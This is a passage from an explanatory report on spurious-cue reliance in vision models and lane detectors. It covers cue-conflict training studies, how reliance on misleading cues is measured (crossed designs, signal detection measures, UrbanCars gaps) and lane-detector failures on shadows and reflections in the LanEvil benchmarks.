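The steepest fall comes between 0.75 and 1. At 0.75, the texture still indicates the wrong class in a quarter of the training images, so a probe that follows it makes errors on them, but at 1 no such images remain. Accuracy on the matched set rose instead, from 0.617 to 0.987 for digits and from 0.579 to 1.000 for CIFAR-10, so an ordinary test would have ranked the probes that relied most on texture highest.

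Training on degraded input did little to help when the texture still predicted every label. It raised conflict accuracy on digits only from 0.005 to 0.038, and on CIFAR-10 conflict accuracy was lower than with clear input. When Park and colleagues removed the texture from the CIFAR-10 test images, probes trained on degraded input classified only 12.9 per cent correctly, compared with 35.6 per cent for probes trained on clear input and 65.9 per cent for those trained with textures that matched the label only by chance. The degradation seems to have made the objects harder to learn without making the texture any less useful.

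One comparison suggests that probes trained at low match probabilities did not simply learn less of everything. On the features of one vision transformer, a probe trained at a match probability of 0.50 had a matched accuracy of 0.894 and a conflict accuracy of 0.725. A probe trained on degraded images with a perfect texture had almost the same matched accuracy, 0.891, but a conflict accuracy of 0.037.

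Making the texture fainter did not remove the effect either. At 15 per cent texture, the weakest overlay, CIFAR-10 conflict accuracy was 0.704 with chance-level matching and 0.282 with perfect matching. At 50 per cent texture, the figures were 0.520 and 0.078. Accuracy was higher with the fainter texture, but probes still learned to follow the texture when it was always right.

End-to-end training on CIFAR-10 gave a less encouraging result. Networks first trained with chance-level textures had a conflict accuracy of 0.305 and a cue-choice rate of 0.068. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned these networks, continuing their training on new images in which texture strongly predicted the label. After one pass, conflict accuracy was 0.047 and the cue-choice rate was 0.827. After 48 passes, all the networks followed the texture in every conflict case, whatever their earlier training.

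Even before fine-tuning, about 63 per cent of the answers from the chance-level networks matched neither the object nor the texture. These networks had avoided the shortcut but recognised the objects poorly. On easier tasks, the benefit of early training lasted longer. A small network trained on digits with a match probability of 0.25 still had a conflict accuracy of 0.633 after one pass of fine-tuning. In a task with four simple shapes, a network trained first on random textures finished with a conflict accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.056 after ordinary training.

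The study is a single preprint in which the researchers added textures to small images. A road scene contains many cues, and none is likely to match the label every time. The exact figures are therefore unlikely to carry over to driving systems. The order of the results is more convincing because it was the same for digits and photographs and at all four overlay strengths.

### Training that imitates infant vision

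Degraded training images had a much better effect in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their sight improves over years. The researchers combined published measurements of vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule that showed networks gradually clearer images.

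The schedule changed the sharpness, colour and contrast of each image. Blur simulated poor acuity. For an infant who must be 20 feet from a detail that an adult with normal vision can see at 600 feet, the blur had a standard deviation of 4 pixels in an image 100 pixels wide. Images began in grey and gradually gained full colour. To simulate low sensitivity to contrast, the software separated each image into patterns of different fineness, from broad areas of light and dark to tiny details, and deleted every pattern weaker than a threshold, which fell as the simulated child grew older.

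Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. When trained on clear images, the network followed shape in 34 per cent of its shape-or-texture answers and classified 62.99 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. The version of the training schedule that favoured accuracy raised these figures to 70 per cent and 65.03 per cent. A balanced version raised the share of shape answers to 83 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The strongest version raised the share of shape answers to 90 per cent, close to the human figure.

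The networks also became less dependent on context. In one test, the arrangement of a natural scene formed a hidden shape, such as a bird made out of parts of a city. The strongest version, trained on ImageNet, identified the shape in 36.2 per cent of images, compared with 8.7 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. It named the scene instead in 20.1 per cent, compared with around 60 per cent for most other models. A network trained on repainted photographs gave a high share of shape answers in tests like the cat-and-elephant one but identified only 14.3 per cent of the hidden shapes, which shows that a network can stop following texture and still rely on the scene.

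The researchers then damaged test images in 16 ways, each at five levels of severity. At high severity, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate under problems such as heavy compression. The weather effects included rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window, but not fog.

The contrast schedule alone raised the share of shape answers to 73 per cent, while the blur schedule alone raised it only to 41 per cent. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the gap is large. Lu and colleagues also trained networks with the same degradations in random order, using three runs for each condition. After the first 20 simulated months, these networks followed shape less often than those whose images became clearer in the natural order.

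The ordinary network was also trained on some randomly blurred and greyscale images, a common way of adding variety, but this occasional degradation was not enough to make it favour shape.

### When degraded training images help

Park and colleagues found that degradation did not prevent shortcut learning, while Lu and colleagues found that it produced networks that relied on shape. These results are compatible if the outcome depends on which cue survives the degradation. Lu and colleagues' contrast schedule removed weak patterns, which carry much of the texture in a photograph, and kept strong, broad ones, which carry much of the overall shape. In Park and colleagues' experiments, enough texture survived for probes to keep using it. When the object was heavily suppressed, probes trained on degraded input followed the texture in 98.1 per cent of cases.

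This explanation is an inference, because neither study applied both treatments to the same images. The closest direct test is the Waterbirds work by Hermann and colleagues. They left the bird intact and altered the background with noise, blur-like filtering or the removal of whole patches. Each change made networks rely more on the bird, so degrading the spurious cue alone shifts reliance towards the intended one, at least for backgrounds. They did not test damage to the entire image, which fog and darkness usually cause.

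The weak effect of blur also fits this account. Blur raised the share of shape answers by about 6 percentage points in the experiment by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith and by 7 in the blur-only schedule of Lu and colleagues. It removes fine texture but also softens the outlines that define a shape. Repainting the photographs had a far larger effect. It left each image full of sharp texture, but that texture was no longer informative, much as in the chance-level condition of Park and colleagues.

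Networks trained on the developmental schedule kept their preference for shape even as the images became clearer and natural textures became usable again. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding benefit almost disappeared after one pass of fine-tuning. This difference between the studies is harder to explain, but the most likely reason is that natural textures are imperfect cues, so a network that also uses shape makes fewer errors. Shape adds little when an injected texture nearly always predicts the answer. The gradual return of detail may also have helped preserve the shape preference. An experiment that ended the developmental schedule with a nearly perfect spurious cue could distinguish between these explanations.

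### Training on synthetic fog and night images

Developers often prepare a system for bad weather by adding artificial fog or darkness to clear photographs. None of the training studies described here tested this method on roads, so what follows is inferred from their results.

Adding fog to training photographs does not change how often features appear together. If tar seams run beside the lane line in 95 per cent of the clear images, they also do so in 95 per cent of the foggy copies. The system may usefully learn what faint paint looks like, but it gets no new evidence that seams are a poor guide to the lane. The closest condition in Park and colleagues' work is degraded input with a predictive texture, where conflict accuracy stayed close to zero.

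The effect also depends on distance, because fog weakens distant features more than near ones. When visibility is 100 metres, the features of a pedestrian 10 metres away are about five times as strong, relative to those of trees 50 metres away, as they are in clear air. Training on such images should reduce reliance on the trees. If the intended cue is a lane line 50 metres away and the spurious cue is a seam 10 metres away, fog strengthens the seam relative to the lane line by the same factor, and training could increase reliance on the seam.

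Labels for images with added fog usually come from the clear original, so they may mark a lane line that the fog has completely hidden. The system can reduce its error on such an image only by inferring the line from the road edge, nearby traffic or patterns learned from other images. Training on many of these images would teach it to fill in missing lines. Developers could avoid this by removing labels for anything the fog hides, or by training the system to indicate when it cannot detect a line.

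Artificial night images can introduce shortcuts that the originals lacked. For example, if the software adds lit headlamps to every vehicle, the lamps become a perfect cue for "vehicle", and a system trained on these images may miss a parked car with its lights off.

A better training set would include degraded images in which the spurious cue is wrong, such as foggy roads where the seam leaves the lane or unlit cars at night. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, conflict accuracy was 0.449 when a quarter of the training textures were wrong and 0.114 when none were, which suggests that even a moderate share of such cases helps. These images would have to stay in the training set to the end, because a final round of fine-tuning on only ordinary local roads, where seams nearly always follow the lane, could undo much of the benefit.

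## How reliance on a spurious cue is measured

Suppose a lane-keeping system finds the correct lane boundary in 95 per cent of clear images and 70 per cent of foggy ones. The 25-point drop could come entirely from missed lines, so it does not show whether the system relies on tar seams. To find out, a tester has to change the seam while holding visibility constant, then repeat the comparison at another level of visibility.

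### Crossing visibility with the state of the cue

The basic design combines two levels of visibility, clear and degraded, with three cue states: agreeing, conflicting and absent. An agreeing cue points to the right answer, like a road seam that runs along the painted line, while a conflicting cue points to a wrong answer, like a seam that veers across the lane. Ideally, each road scene appears in all six combinations, so that differences in traffic, bends or worn paint cannot explain the result.

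The figures in this table are invented.

| Visibility | Cue agrees | Cue absent | Cue conflicts | Gap between agreeing and conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 95% | 92% | 6 points |
| Fog | 90% | 70% | 55% | 35 points |

In fog, the seam adds 20 points when it points to the right answer and subtracts 15 when it points to the wrong one. In clear air, it adds or subtracts only 3. If the system ignored seams, the three figures in the fog row would be about equal, even if all three were low.

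Fog lowers accuracy by 8 points when the seam agrees with the line and by 37 points when it conflicts. On roads where seams usually follow the lane, the two would agree in most of an ordinary test set, and the measured drop would be close to 8 points.

The wider gap in fog does not necessarily mean that the seam influences the decision more. Accuracy in clear air is already 95 per cent and can rise only slightly, so the same influence can change accuracy by a few points in clear air and by many more in fog. Odds allow a fairer comparison. In clear air without a seam, the odds of a right answer are 19 to 1. An agreeing seam multiplies them by 2.6, and a conflicting seam by 0.61. If the seam changed the odds by the same factors in fog, accuracy would be about 86 per cent with an agreeing seam and 59 per cent with a conflicting one.

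That is already a gap of 27 points. Most of the growth could therefore come from weaker evidence for the line, as in the classifier with fixed weights, and only the rest suggests that the seam's influence increased. The car follows the seam too often in either case, but a designer looking for the cause needs to distinguish weaker evidence for the line from a stronger influence of the seam.

### Telling cue-following errors from random ones

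The system in the table is wrong in 45 per cent of foggy conflict cases. The cue-choice rate shows how often it chose the seam, which the error rate alone does not. Suppose the software must pick the lane boundary from ten candidate positions, one of which is the seam. One system might pick the seam in 40 per cent of conflict cases and another wrong position in 5 per cent, while a second might pick the seam in 5 per cent and other wrong positions in 40 per cent. Both have a conflict accuracy of 55 per cent, but only the first clearly follows the seam, because the second picks it no more often than if its errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong positions.

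Errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong positions, so a better baseline is the error rate at the seam's position when the same scenes are shown with the seam removed. If the software still picks that position in 4 per cent of them, only the excess over 4 per cent is evidence that it follows the seam. Reports of "no line" are misses and should be counted separately. When a test allows only two answers, every error matches the conflicting cue, so the cue-choice rate gives no information beyond conflict accuracy.

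Many studies combine the two rates into one figure. The shape-bias score in the cat-and-elephant experiments is n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8 per cent shape answers and 2 per cent texture answers gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 per cent. In a fog test, the score could rise just because texture had become harder to recognise.

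The permitted answers also affect the result. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, a test that permits only "cat" and "dog" records "cat". On the standard conflict images, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent when they could use any label. With restricted labels, the figures rose to 20 and 30 per cent.

Some of these images were unclear even to people. Kim and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well people agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. It rose to 0.98 and 0.80 with new images that showed each cue separately. If people cannot identify a texture, a network's failure to follow it is weak evidence about whether the network prefers shape. Testers should therefore check that each cue is recognisable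 by itself, and report conflict accuracy and the cue-choice rate separately.

### Signal detection theory

Some systems only have to decide whether something is present. A lane detector might receive images of painted lines and images of tar seams, and answer "line" or "no line" for each. The hit rate, H, is the share of line images it calls "line". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of seam images it calls "line".

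Signal detection theory assumes that the system reduces each image to a single number, the strength of the evidence for a line, and answers "line" when this number exceeds a threshold. Two measures then describe its performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from lines and the average evidence from seams, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the system is biased towards "line" and positive when it is biased towards "no line". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which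 reverses the direction of bias that a negative or positive value indicates.

The following rates are also invented.

| Visibility | Hits | False alarms on seams | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Fog | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |

The fall in d′ means lines and seams produce much more similar evidence in fog. If the system were shown one image of each, the line would produce stronger evidence of a line than the seam in about 99 per cent of pairs in clear air and 78 per cent in fog. The change in c means the system has also become biased towards answering "line". If sensitivity had fallen by the same amount and c had stayed at 0, the system would have had 71 per cent hits and 29 per cent false alarms. The bias raises the hit rate by 9 points and the false alarm rate by 11.

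Accuracy does not separate a change in the ability to tell two classes apart from a change in the readiness to give one answer. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One accepts 84 per cent of the old faces and 16 per cent of the new ones, and is right 84 per cent of the time. The other accepts 98 per cent of the old faces and 50 per cent of the new ones, and is right 74 per cent of the time. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they tell old faces from new ones equally well, but the second person says "old" more readily.

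A negative c may mean that the system is relying more on its prior. Expectations can have this effect in people. *Mistaking imagination for reality* reports that people are more ready to say that a stimulus is present while they imagine a matching one. But c can also change while the software's threshold stays the same. If the threshold and the spread of the software's evidence are the same in both rows of the table, the average evidence from lines has fallen by 0.8 standard deviations in fog and the average evidence from seams has risen by 1.4. The midpoint between the two averages has moved up, so the unchanged threshold now lies below it. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, a study of human vision, makes the similar point that a shift in c can come from a change in how the senses encode a stimulus.

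The value of c also depends on which images count as containing no line. Suppose that the same system in the same fog has false alarms on only 10 per cent of images of bare asphalt. Then d′ is 2.12 and c is +0.22, a bias towards "no line", although neither the software nor its hit rate has changed. A useful test therefore includes both seams and bare asphalt. If fog raises false alarms mainly on seams, the system is mistaking seams for lines. An equal rise on bare asphalt, where nothing resembles a line, suggests that the cause is the prior or context.

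The formulas assume that the evidence from lines and from seams follows two normal curves of equal width. This may not hold in fog, because images of lines at many distances could vary more than images of nearby seams. Testers cannot detect this problem from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the software produces a confidence score, they can vary the threshold and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under this curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths.

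Very good performance can make d′ impossible to calculate, because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of images of each kind. With this correction, no false alarms in 50 images gives a z(F) of −2.33, and none in 500 gives −3.09. The larger test gives a higher d′ for the same error-free performance, so the clear and foggy tests should use the same number of images.

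### Accuracy gaps with more than one cue

Real scenes contain several spurious cues at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to measure reliance on two of them, the background and a nearby object. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network has to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck.

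In training, the background and the other object each matched the type of car in 95 per cent of images. The matches were independent, so both cues were right in 90.25 per cent of images, exactly one was wrong in 9.5 per cent, and both were wrong in 0.25 per cent. The test set contained every combination equally often.

The researchers calculated average accuracy on the test set, weighting each combination by its frequency in training, and subtracted this average from the accuracy on particular combinations. The background gap is measured on images where only the background is wrong, the co-occurring-object gap on images where only the co-occurring object is wrong, and the combined gap on images where both are wrong.

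| UrbanCars, standard training | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 97.6% | – |
| Only the background conflicts | 82.3% | −15.3 points |
| Only the other object conflicts | 86.4% | −11.2 points |
| Both conflict | 28.4% | −69.2 points |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the network follows the cues. Random guessing between two types would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 28.4 per cent means the network usually chose the type indicated by the background and the object. The combined gap is also far larger than the sum of the other two. When only one cue was wrong, the other cue and the car itself were usually enough for the network to answer correctly.

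Measuring reliance on only one cue can be misleading. CutMix, a training method that replaces patches of training images with patches from other images, reduced the co-occurring-object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but increased the background gap from 15.3 to 45 points.

The uncommon background in these groups points to the wrong type of car, although Li and colleagues sometimes describe the cue as absent. The gaps therefore correspond roughly to the difference between agreeing and conflicting cases in the fog table. They do not separate how much a correct cue helps from how much a wrong one hurts. A small gap also does not guarantee high accuracy. One method reduced the combined gap to 6.3 points, but its average accuracy was 71.1 per cent. To learn how fog affects the gaps, a tester would need to calculate them separately for clear and degraded images.

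### Separating the cue from the damage done by adding it

Li and colleagues tested another cue by adding it to existing photographs. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they put a similar translucent watermark on every test photograph, the overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

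The rise for cartons is good evidence that the network uses the watermark. The overall fall is harder to interpret, because the average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, far less than the 26.7-point loss of accuracy. Probabilities and accuracies are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the watermark also lowered accuracy in other ways, perhaps by covering part of the object.

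Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, define a vision-language model's reliance on a cue as its error rate after a misleading edit minus its error rate after a matched edit that does not mislead. To test reliance on text, they paste a sentence onto a photograph. The misleading version denies that a visible object is present, and the control version confirms it. Both sentences cover part of the image, so comparing them can separate the effect of the misleading text from the effect of covering the image.

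The researchers erase an object from a photograph, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask a model whether the object is there. As a control, they also ask about an unrelated object that is absent from the edited image. A model that answers "yes" to every question makes the same error on both, so its measured reliance is zero. The researchers also made placebo edits, which changed two models' answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

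Reliance measured in this way predicted failures on unedited photographs. Nine models that the researchers had not used to design the measure ranked in almost the same order by reliance on text as by errors on photographs of objects with misleading handwritten stickers (rank correlation 0.93). Reliance on context also predicted which models wrongly reported objects as present in ordinary photographs, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's general tendency to answer "yes". Reliance on text and reliance on context showed no clear relationship, so testers cannot infer one from the other.

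Mohammad and Younis then estimate a model's error in a new setting as its ordinary error plus its reliance multiplied by the share of cases in which the cue misleads. If one model has an ordinary error of 5 per cent and a reliance of 30 points, and another has 10 per cent and 10 points, the second has the lower estimated error only when the cue misleads in more than a quarter of cases. In preplanned tests where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by this estimate gave an error of 18.8 per cent on two image collections, compared with 30.4 per cent when choosing by ordinary error. Contrary to their prediction, using the estimate did not help on a third collection.

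The calculation assumes that a model's error rate is constant within the misleading cases and within the rest. This assumption would fail if some images were much foggier than others, so a tester would have to measure both ordinary error and reliance at each level of visibility.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Another approach is to damage one region of the image and leave the rest clear. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with an outline of the object in each. They added random noise either inside or outside the outline, at seven levels, and measured accuracy each time. All the models classified at least 90 per cent of the clean test images correctly.

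A model that depends mostly on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise covers the object. The researchers express this as relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / [2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)]

Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average. For example, a model with an a_bg of 80 per cent and an a_fg of 60 per cent has an average of 70 per cent. The largest difference possible with that average is 60 points, between 100 and 40 per cent, so the RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. This scaling lets researchers compare models that tolerate noise to different degrees. A score of zero means that noise lowers accuracy equally in either place, and a negative score means that noise on the background lowers it more.

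Models were more sensitive to the object on average, but not in every class. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm, and the researchers found that models relied on water and coasts. Training ResNets to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network, greatly lowered their RFS. As noise increased, the RFS of vision transformers rose, while the RFS of ResNets stayed mostly stable. This does not show that transformers would focus on the object in fog, because one region of every test image remained clean.

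The test shows which region a model uses, but not whether using that region causes errors. The background was presumably typical of the object in most of the photographs, so a model could use it and still be right. The noise may also disturb a network in ways unrelated to the cue. Moayeri and colleagues saw a related problem when they replaced backgrounds with plain grey, which removes the background cue. Some models became much less accurate, and training a new final layer on the grey images restored the performance of the transformers but not of the other models. Part of the accuracy lost on such images can therefore come from the unfamiliar background rather than the missing cue.

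The same problem arises in the crossed design. If images in the "absent" condition look strange, accuracy in that condition falls, which makes the cue appear more helpful when it agrees and less harmful when it conflicts. The difference in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting cases does not depend on the absent condition.

### Threats to validity

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced an answer, and they are useful for suggesting which spurious cues to test. Moayeri and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which calculates these maps from a network's gradients, and the maps helped them find suspicious images, such as ships recognised by water. They also compared the highlighted area with the outline of the object. The average overlap was similar across models, even though the models had differed greatly in the noise test.

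*Where To Look?* (2026) found similar evidence in vision-language models. It compared the causal importance of parts of the image encoder with their spatial alignment, and the correlations were close to zero for most models. The result also varied with the type of damage to the image. For LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation was 0.04 when a generative model corrupted the image and −0.02 when the researchers blurred it.

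Removing parts of the image gives more direct evidence than a map. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removes one token at a time, each representing a patch of the image, and measures the effect on the model. This method could still miss a cue that appears twice. If either of two patches of grass is enough to produce the answer "cow", removing one changes little, just as the UrbanCars network usually handled one wrong cue but not two.

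A model does not necessarily follow a spurious correlation in its training data. The three models in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) did not seem to have learned the background cue in the Waterbirds images, so one of the study's measures was too noisy to use. A good test should therefore include a model known to follow the cue, to confirm that the method can detect reliance.

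Artificial fog makes the crossed design possible because the tester can show exactly the same road with and without it. But a system might learn to cope with artificial fog, which usually lacks the halos around lamps, and still follow a bright reflection in real fog. In real fog, drivers slow down, turn on their lights and leave larger gaps, so foggy and clear recordings differ in more than visibility. A reasonable compromise is to measure reliance with artificial fog, then use a smaller set of real recordings to check whether the systems that relied most on the seam also follow it most often in real fog.

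Fog can also hide the spurious cue. If the line and the seam are both far away, dense fog hides them both, and the gap between agreeing and conflicting cases shrinks towards zero. The system may then appear to have stopped relying on seams, even though it will still follow one that is close enough to see. The tester can check for this by measuring how often the system detects the seam with no line present, at each level of visibility. It also helps to degrade the line and the seam separately, whereas hiding the entire scene tests only the system's prior. If the cue-choice rate rises when only the line is faint and falls when only the seam is faint, the system's choice depends on their relative visibility.

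Finally, average accuracy can hide errors on the rare images in which a cue conflicts with the correct answer. In UrbanCars, a network that misclassified every image in which both cues are misleading would lose at most a quarter of a percentage point of weighted average accuracy. With the figures in the fog table, overall accuracy is 89.3 per cent if the seam conflicts with the line in 2 per cent of foggy images and agrees in the rest. A system that followed the seam in every conflict would still score 88.2 per cent.

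A random sample of 1,000 such images would contain only about 20 conflicts, too few for a useful estimate. If measured accuracy on those 20 were 55 per cent, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way, compared with about 5 points for 400 conflicts. Testers therefore have to find or construct conflict cases, report the results separately, and then weight them by how often conflicts occur on the roads where the system will operate. With the fog figures, raising the share of conflicts from 2 to 20 per cent would lower overall accuracy from 89.3 to 83 per cent, even if the system did not change.

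## Road marks, shadows and lights mistaken for the real signal

Cracks, shadows and wet streaks often cross a lane at a slight angle, and they can look enough like paint that a lane detector mistakes them for lane markings. How easily this happens depends on how the detector turns pixels into a lane.

### How older lane detectors find a line

Older detectors follow rules written by a programmer. *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (Aly, 2014) describes one that first converts the camera image into a view from above, assuming that the road is flat. In this view, lane lines are vertical, parallel and of constant width instead of converging towards the horizon.

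A filter then scores each pixel by how closely its surroundings match a bright vertical stripe about 8 cm wide on a darker background. Across the stripe, the filter has this form:

f(x) = (1/σ²) (1 − x²/σ²) exp(−x²/2σ²)

Here x is the horizontal distance from the pixel and σ sets the expected width. The function is positive near the centre and negative on both sides, so the score is high when the centre is brighter than the sides. Any bright feature of about the right width scores well, whatever it is made of. Aly's detector uses only the red channel of the image, so it cannot recognise paint by its colour.

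Even a dark tar seam can produce a positive score on the asphalt just beside it, because the seam then falls under the negative part of the filter. If the seam has the same width and contrast as a painted line, the asphalt beside it scores a little under half as much as the line. With the brightness values used earlier for fog with 100-metre visibility, the asphalt beside a seam 10 metres away would score about 90 per cent as much as a line 50 metres away.

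Next, the detector keeps the highest-scoring 2.5 per cent of pixels, about 480 of the 160 by 120 in the top view, and deletes the rest. It keeps the same number however weak their scores are. If fog weakened every feature equally, the detector would therefore keep the same pixels, but if only the paint faded, pixels from cracks, kerbs or shadows would take its place.

The detector adds up the surviving values in each column to find candidate lines. It then fits many curves to randomly chosen pixels near each candidate and keeps the curve with the best score:

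score = s (1 + k₁l′ + k₂θ′)

The term s is the sum of the pixel values along the curve, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed weights. The length term l′ is 0 for a curve whose length equals the image height and −0.5 for a curve half that length. The term θ′ is 0 for a straight curve and negative for a bent one. A long, straight crack can therefore score higher than a short, worn stretch of paint, even if the paint is brighter.

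Aly tested the detector on four video clips of city streets. When it searched only for the boundaries of the car's own lane, it found 96.3 per cent of them. The number of false detections was between 2 and 5 per cent of the number of real boundaries in three clips, but 38 per cent in the fourth. Most false detections occurred where the right-hand lane had no painted edge and the detector picked out the kerb instead. Aly did not consider this a real problem because a kerb also marks the edge of a lane. However, the detector could also pick out a crack where paint is missing, and a crack may not follow the lane.

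In *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking in Challenging Conditions*, Sultana, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) look for edges, where brightness changes sharply, instead of bright stripes. They set a low threshold so that faded and blurred paint still counts as an edge. Cracks and shadows can also pass this threshold, so the software keeps only lines within a certain range of angles and then takes the longest line on each side as the lane marking. The researchers note that some other lines run parallel to the lane and pass the angle test. If one of these is longer than the visible paint, the length test selects it.

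Their software also predicts each line's position from the previous video frame, so it can report a lane even when both lines are invisible. Because this prediction updates with every frame, a lookalike accepted in one frame could shift the predicted position in the next.

In dense fog, the fixed threshold used by Sultana and colleagues may leave no edges, in which case their detector will miss the line. Aly's detector always keeps its 480 pixels, so it is more likely to mistake something else for the line, although later checks reject very short or strongly bent curves.

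### How neural networks find a line

Current detectors learn to recognise lanes from labelled road images. The table describes the five main types. The entries in the last column are inferred from each design, not taken from test results.

| Type of network | What it predicts | How a lookalike could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Whether each pixel belongs to a lane line | The network labels pixels on a crack as lane |
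| Keypoint | Points along the lines, which it then groups | Points on a crack join a group of points on paint |
| Anchor-based | Corrections to a set of preset lines | A preset line fits a crack better than it fits faded paint |
| Row-wise | The most likely position of the line in each image row | A crack wins in the rows where paint is faint |
| Parameter-based | The coefficients of a curve | A false stretch bends the whole curve |

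A network can use colour, texture and the spacing between lines, so it may reject a crack that would satisfy Aly's rules. It can also use nearby cars and the shape of the road to infer a line hidden behind a lorry. But nobody wrote down the rule it uses. A programmer can see that Sultana and colleagues' software prefers the longest line, but has to test a network to find out whether it does the same.

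### The LanEvil benchmarks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *LanEvil*, the first large benchmark of "environmental illusions", or road features that can mislead lane detectors. They used the CARLA driving simulator to create 94 scenes with editable roads, traffic and lighting. For each type of illusion, they recorded an original drive and then altered versions of the same scene. Detectors trained on 40,000 images without illusions, and the test set contained 50,292 images, some with illusions and some without. Two groups of people marked the lane lines in each image, and a third reviewed the result.

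The benchmark has 14 types of illusion, each at five levels of severity. The road damage category includes cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails. Some repairs form long strips like lane markings, and a guard rail can look like the lane's edge. A second category, traffic obstruction, consists of pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles, which mostly hide the lines rather than resemble them.

The shadows come from streetlights, fences, rails and overhead wires. Some of the most deceptive images show sunlight passing between the bars of a railing, which casts bright stripes that match lane paint in colour and shape. The reflections come from sunlight, streetlights and the surfaces of other vehicles. Sunlight on a wet road mainly hides the paint, but streetlights also reflect in white and yellow, the usual colours of lane lines.

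Zhang, Liu and colleagues published an extension called LanEvil++ in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (July 2026). It keeps the same images but adds two newer networks, LaneFormer and CLRNet, to the original five, so the seven detectors now include several that use attention to relate distant parts of an image. It also adds video clips and questions for vision-language driving models.

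Accuracy in these tests is the share of labelled lane points that the detector predicts to within 20 pixels. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported lines that are right, with recall, the share of real lines found. A reported line counts as right only if more than 85 per cent of its points are correct. The losses below are averages across the seven detectors, calculated from the published results.

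| Category | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Traffic obstruction | 3.0 points | 7.2 points |
| Shadow | 7.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Reflection | 6.9 points | 13.4 points |

Shadows are the worst category by accuracy, and reflections are the worst by F1 score. Across all the images, accuracy fell by 5.3 points and F1 by 10.5. The drop in accuracy was much larger at the most severe level (19.1 points) than at the mildest (2.5 points).

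With illusions, accuracy fell from 90.0 to 84.7 per cent for LaneFormer and from 88.2 to 83.5 per cent for CLRNet. Both of these newer networks were still more accurate with illusions than four of the older networks were without them. The ranking of detectors by robustness depends on whether it is based on accuracy or F1. SCNN, an older segmentation network, lost the least accuracy, at 4.1 points, but had the second-largest loss of F1, at 11.5 points.

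These figures do not measure how often a detector mistook an illusion for a lane line. Accuracy falls whether the detector misses the paint or reports a line in the wrong place, and an extra false line does not affect it. F1 falls when the detector reports false lines, but also when it misses real ones. A cue-choice rate would separate these two errors. To calculate it, the researchers would need to label each crack or shadow as well as each lane, then count how many reported lines lie on the labelled illusions.

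The problem also occurs on real roads. In the original LanEvil study, the researchers drove a camera repeatedly along highways and city streets and picked 1,400 frames containing the 14 types of illusion. They tested LaneATT, an anchor-based network trained on real highway images, on these frames and on ordinary ones. Its accuracy was 7.5 points lower with road damage, 8.6 with traffic, 12.8 with reflections and 13.6 with shadows. The four categories ranked in the same order as in simulation, but every loss was larger. Part of the difference may come from the choice of frames, because real roads recorded at different times also differ in light and weather.

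### Whether the benchmarks test lookalikes in poor visibility

Neither study tests whether a lookalike such as a tyre mark misleads a detector more often when fog or other poor visibility makes the lane paint harder to see. The simulated scenes include 12 kinds of weather for variety, but weather is not a controlled condition. LanEvil++ tests general image damage such as fog-like effects, snow, blur and noise, but only separately from the illusions.

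The reflection category comes closest, because rain and darkness make the lines fainter while adding bright streaks. Since both changes happen together, though, a large loss could come from the fainter lines, the streaks or an interaction between them.

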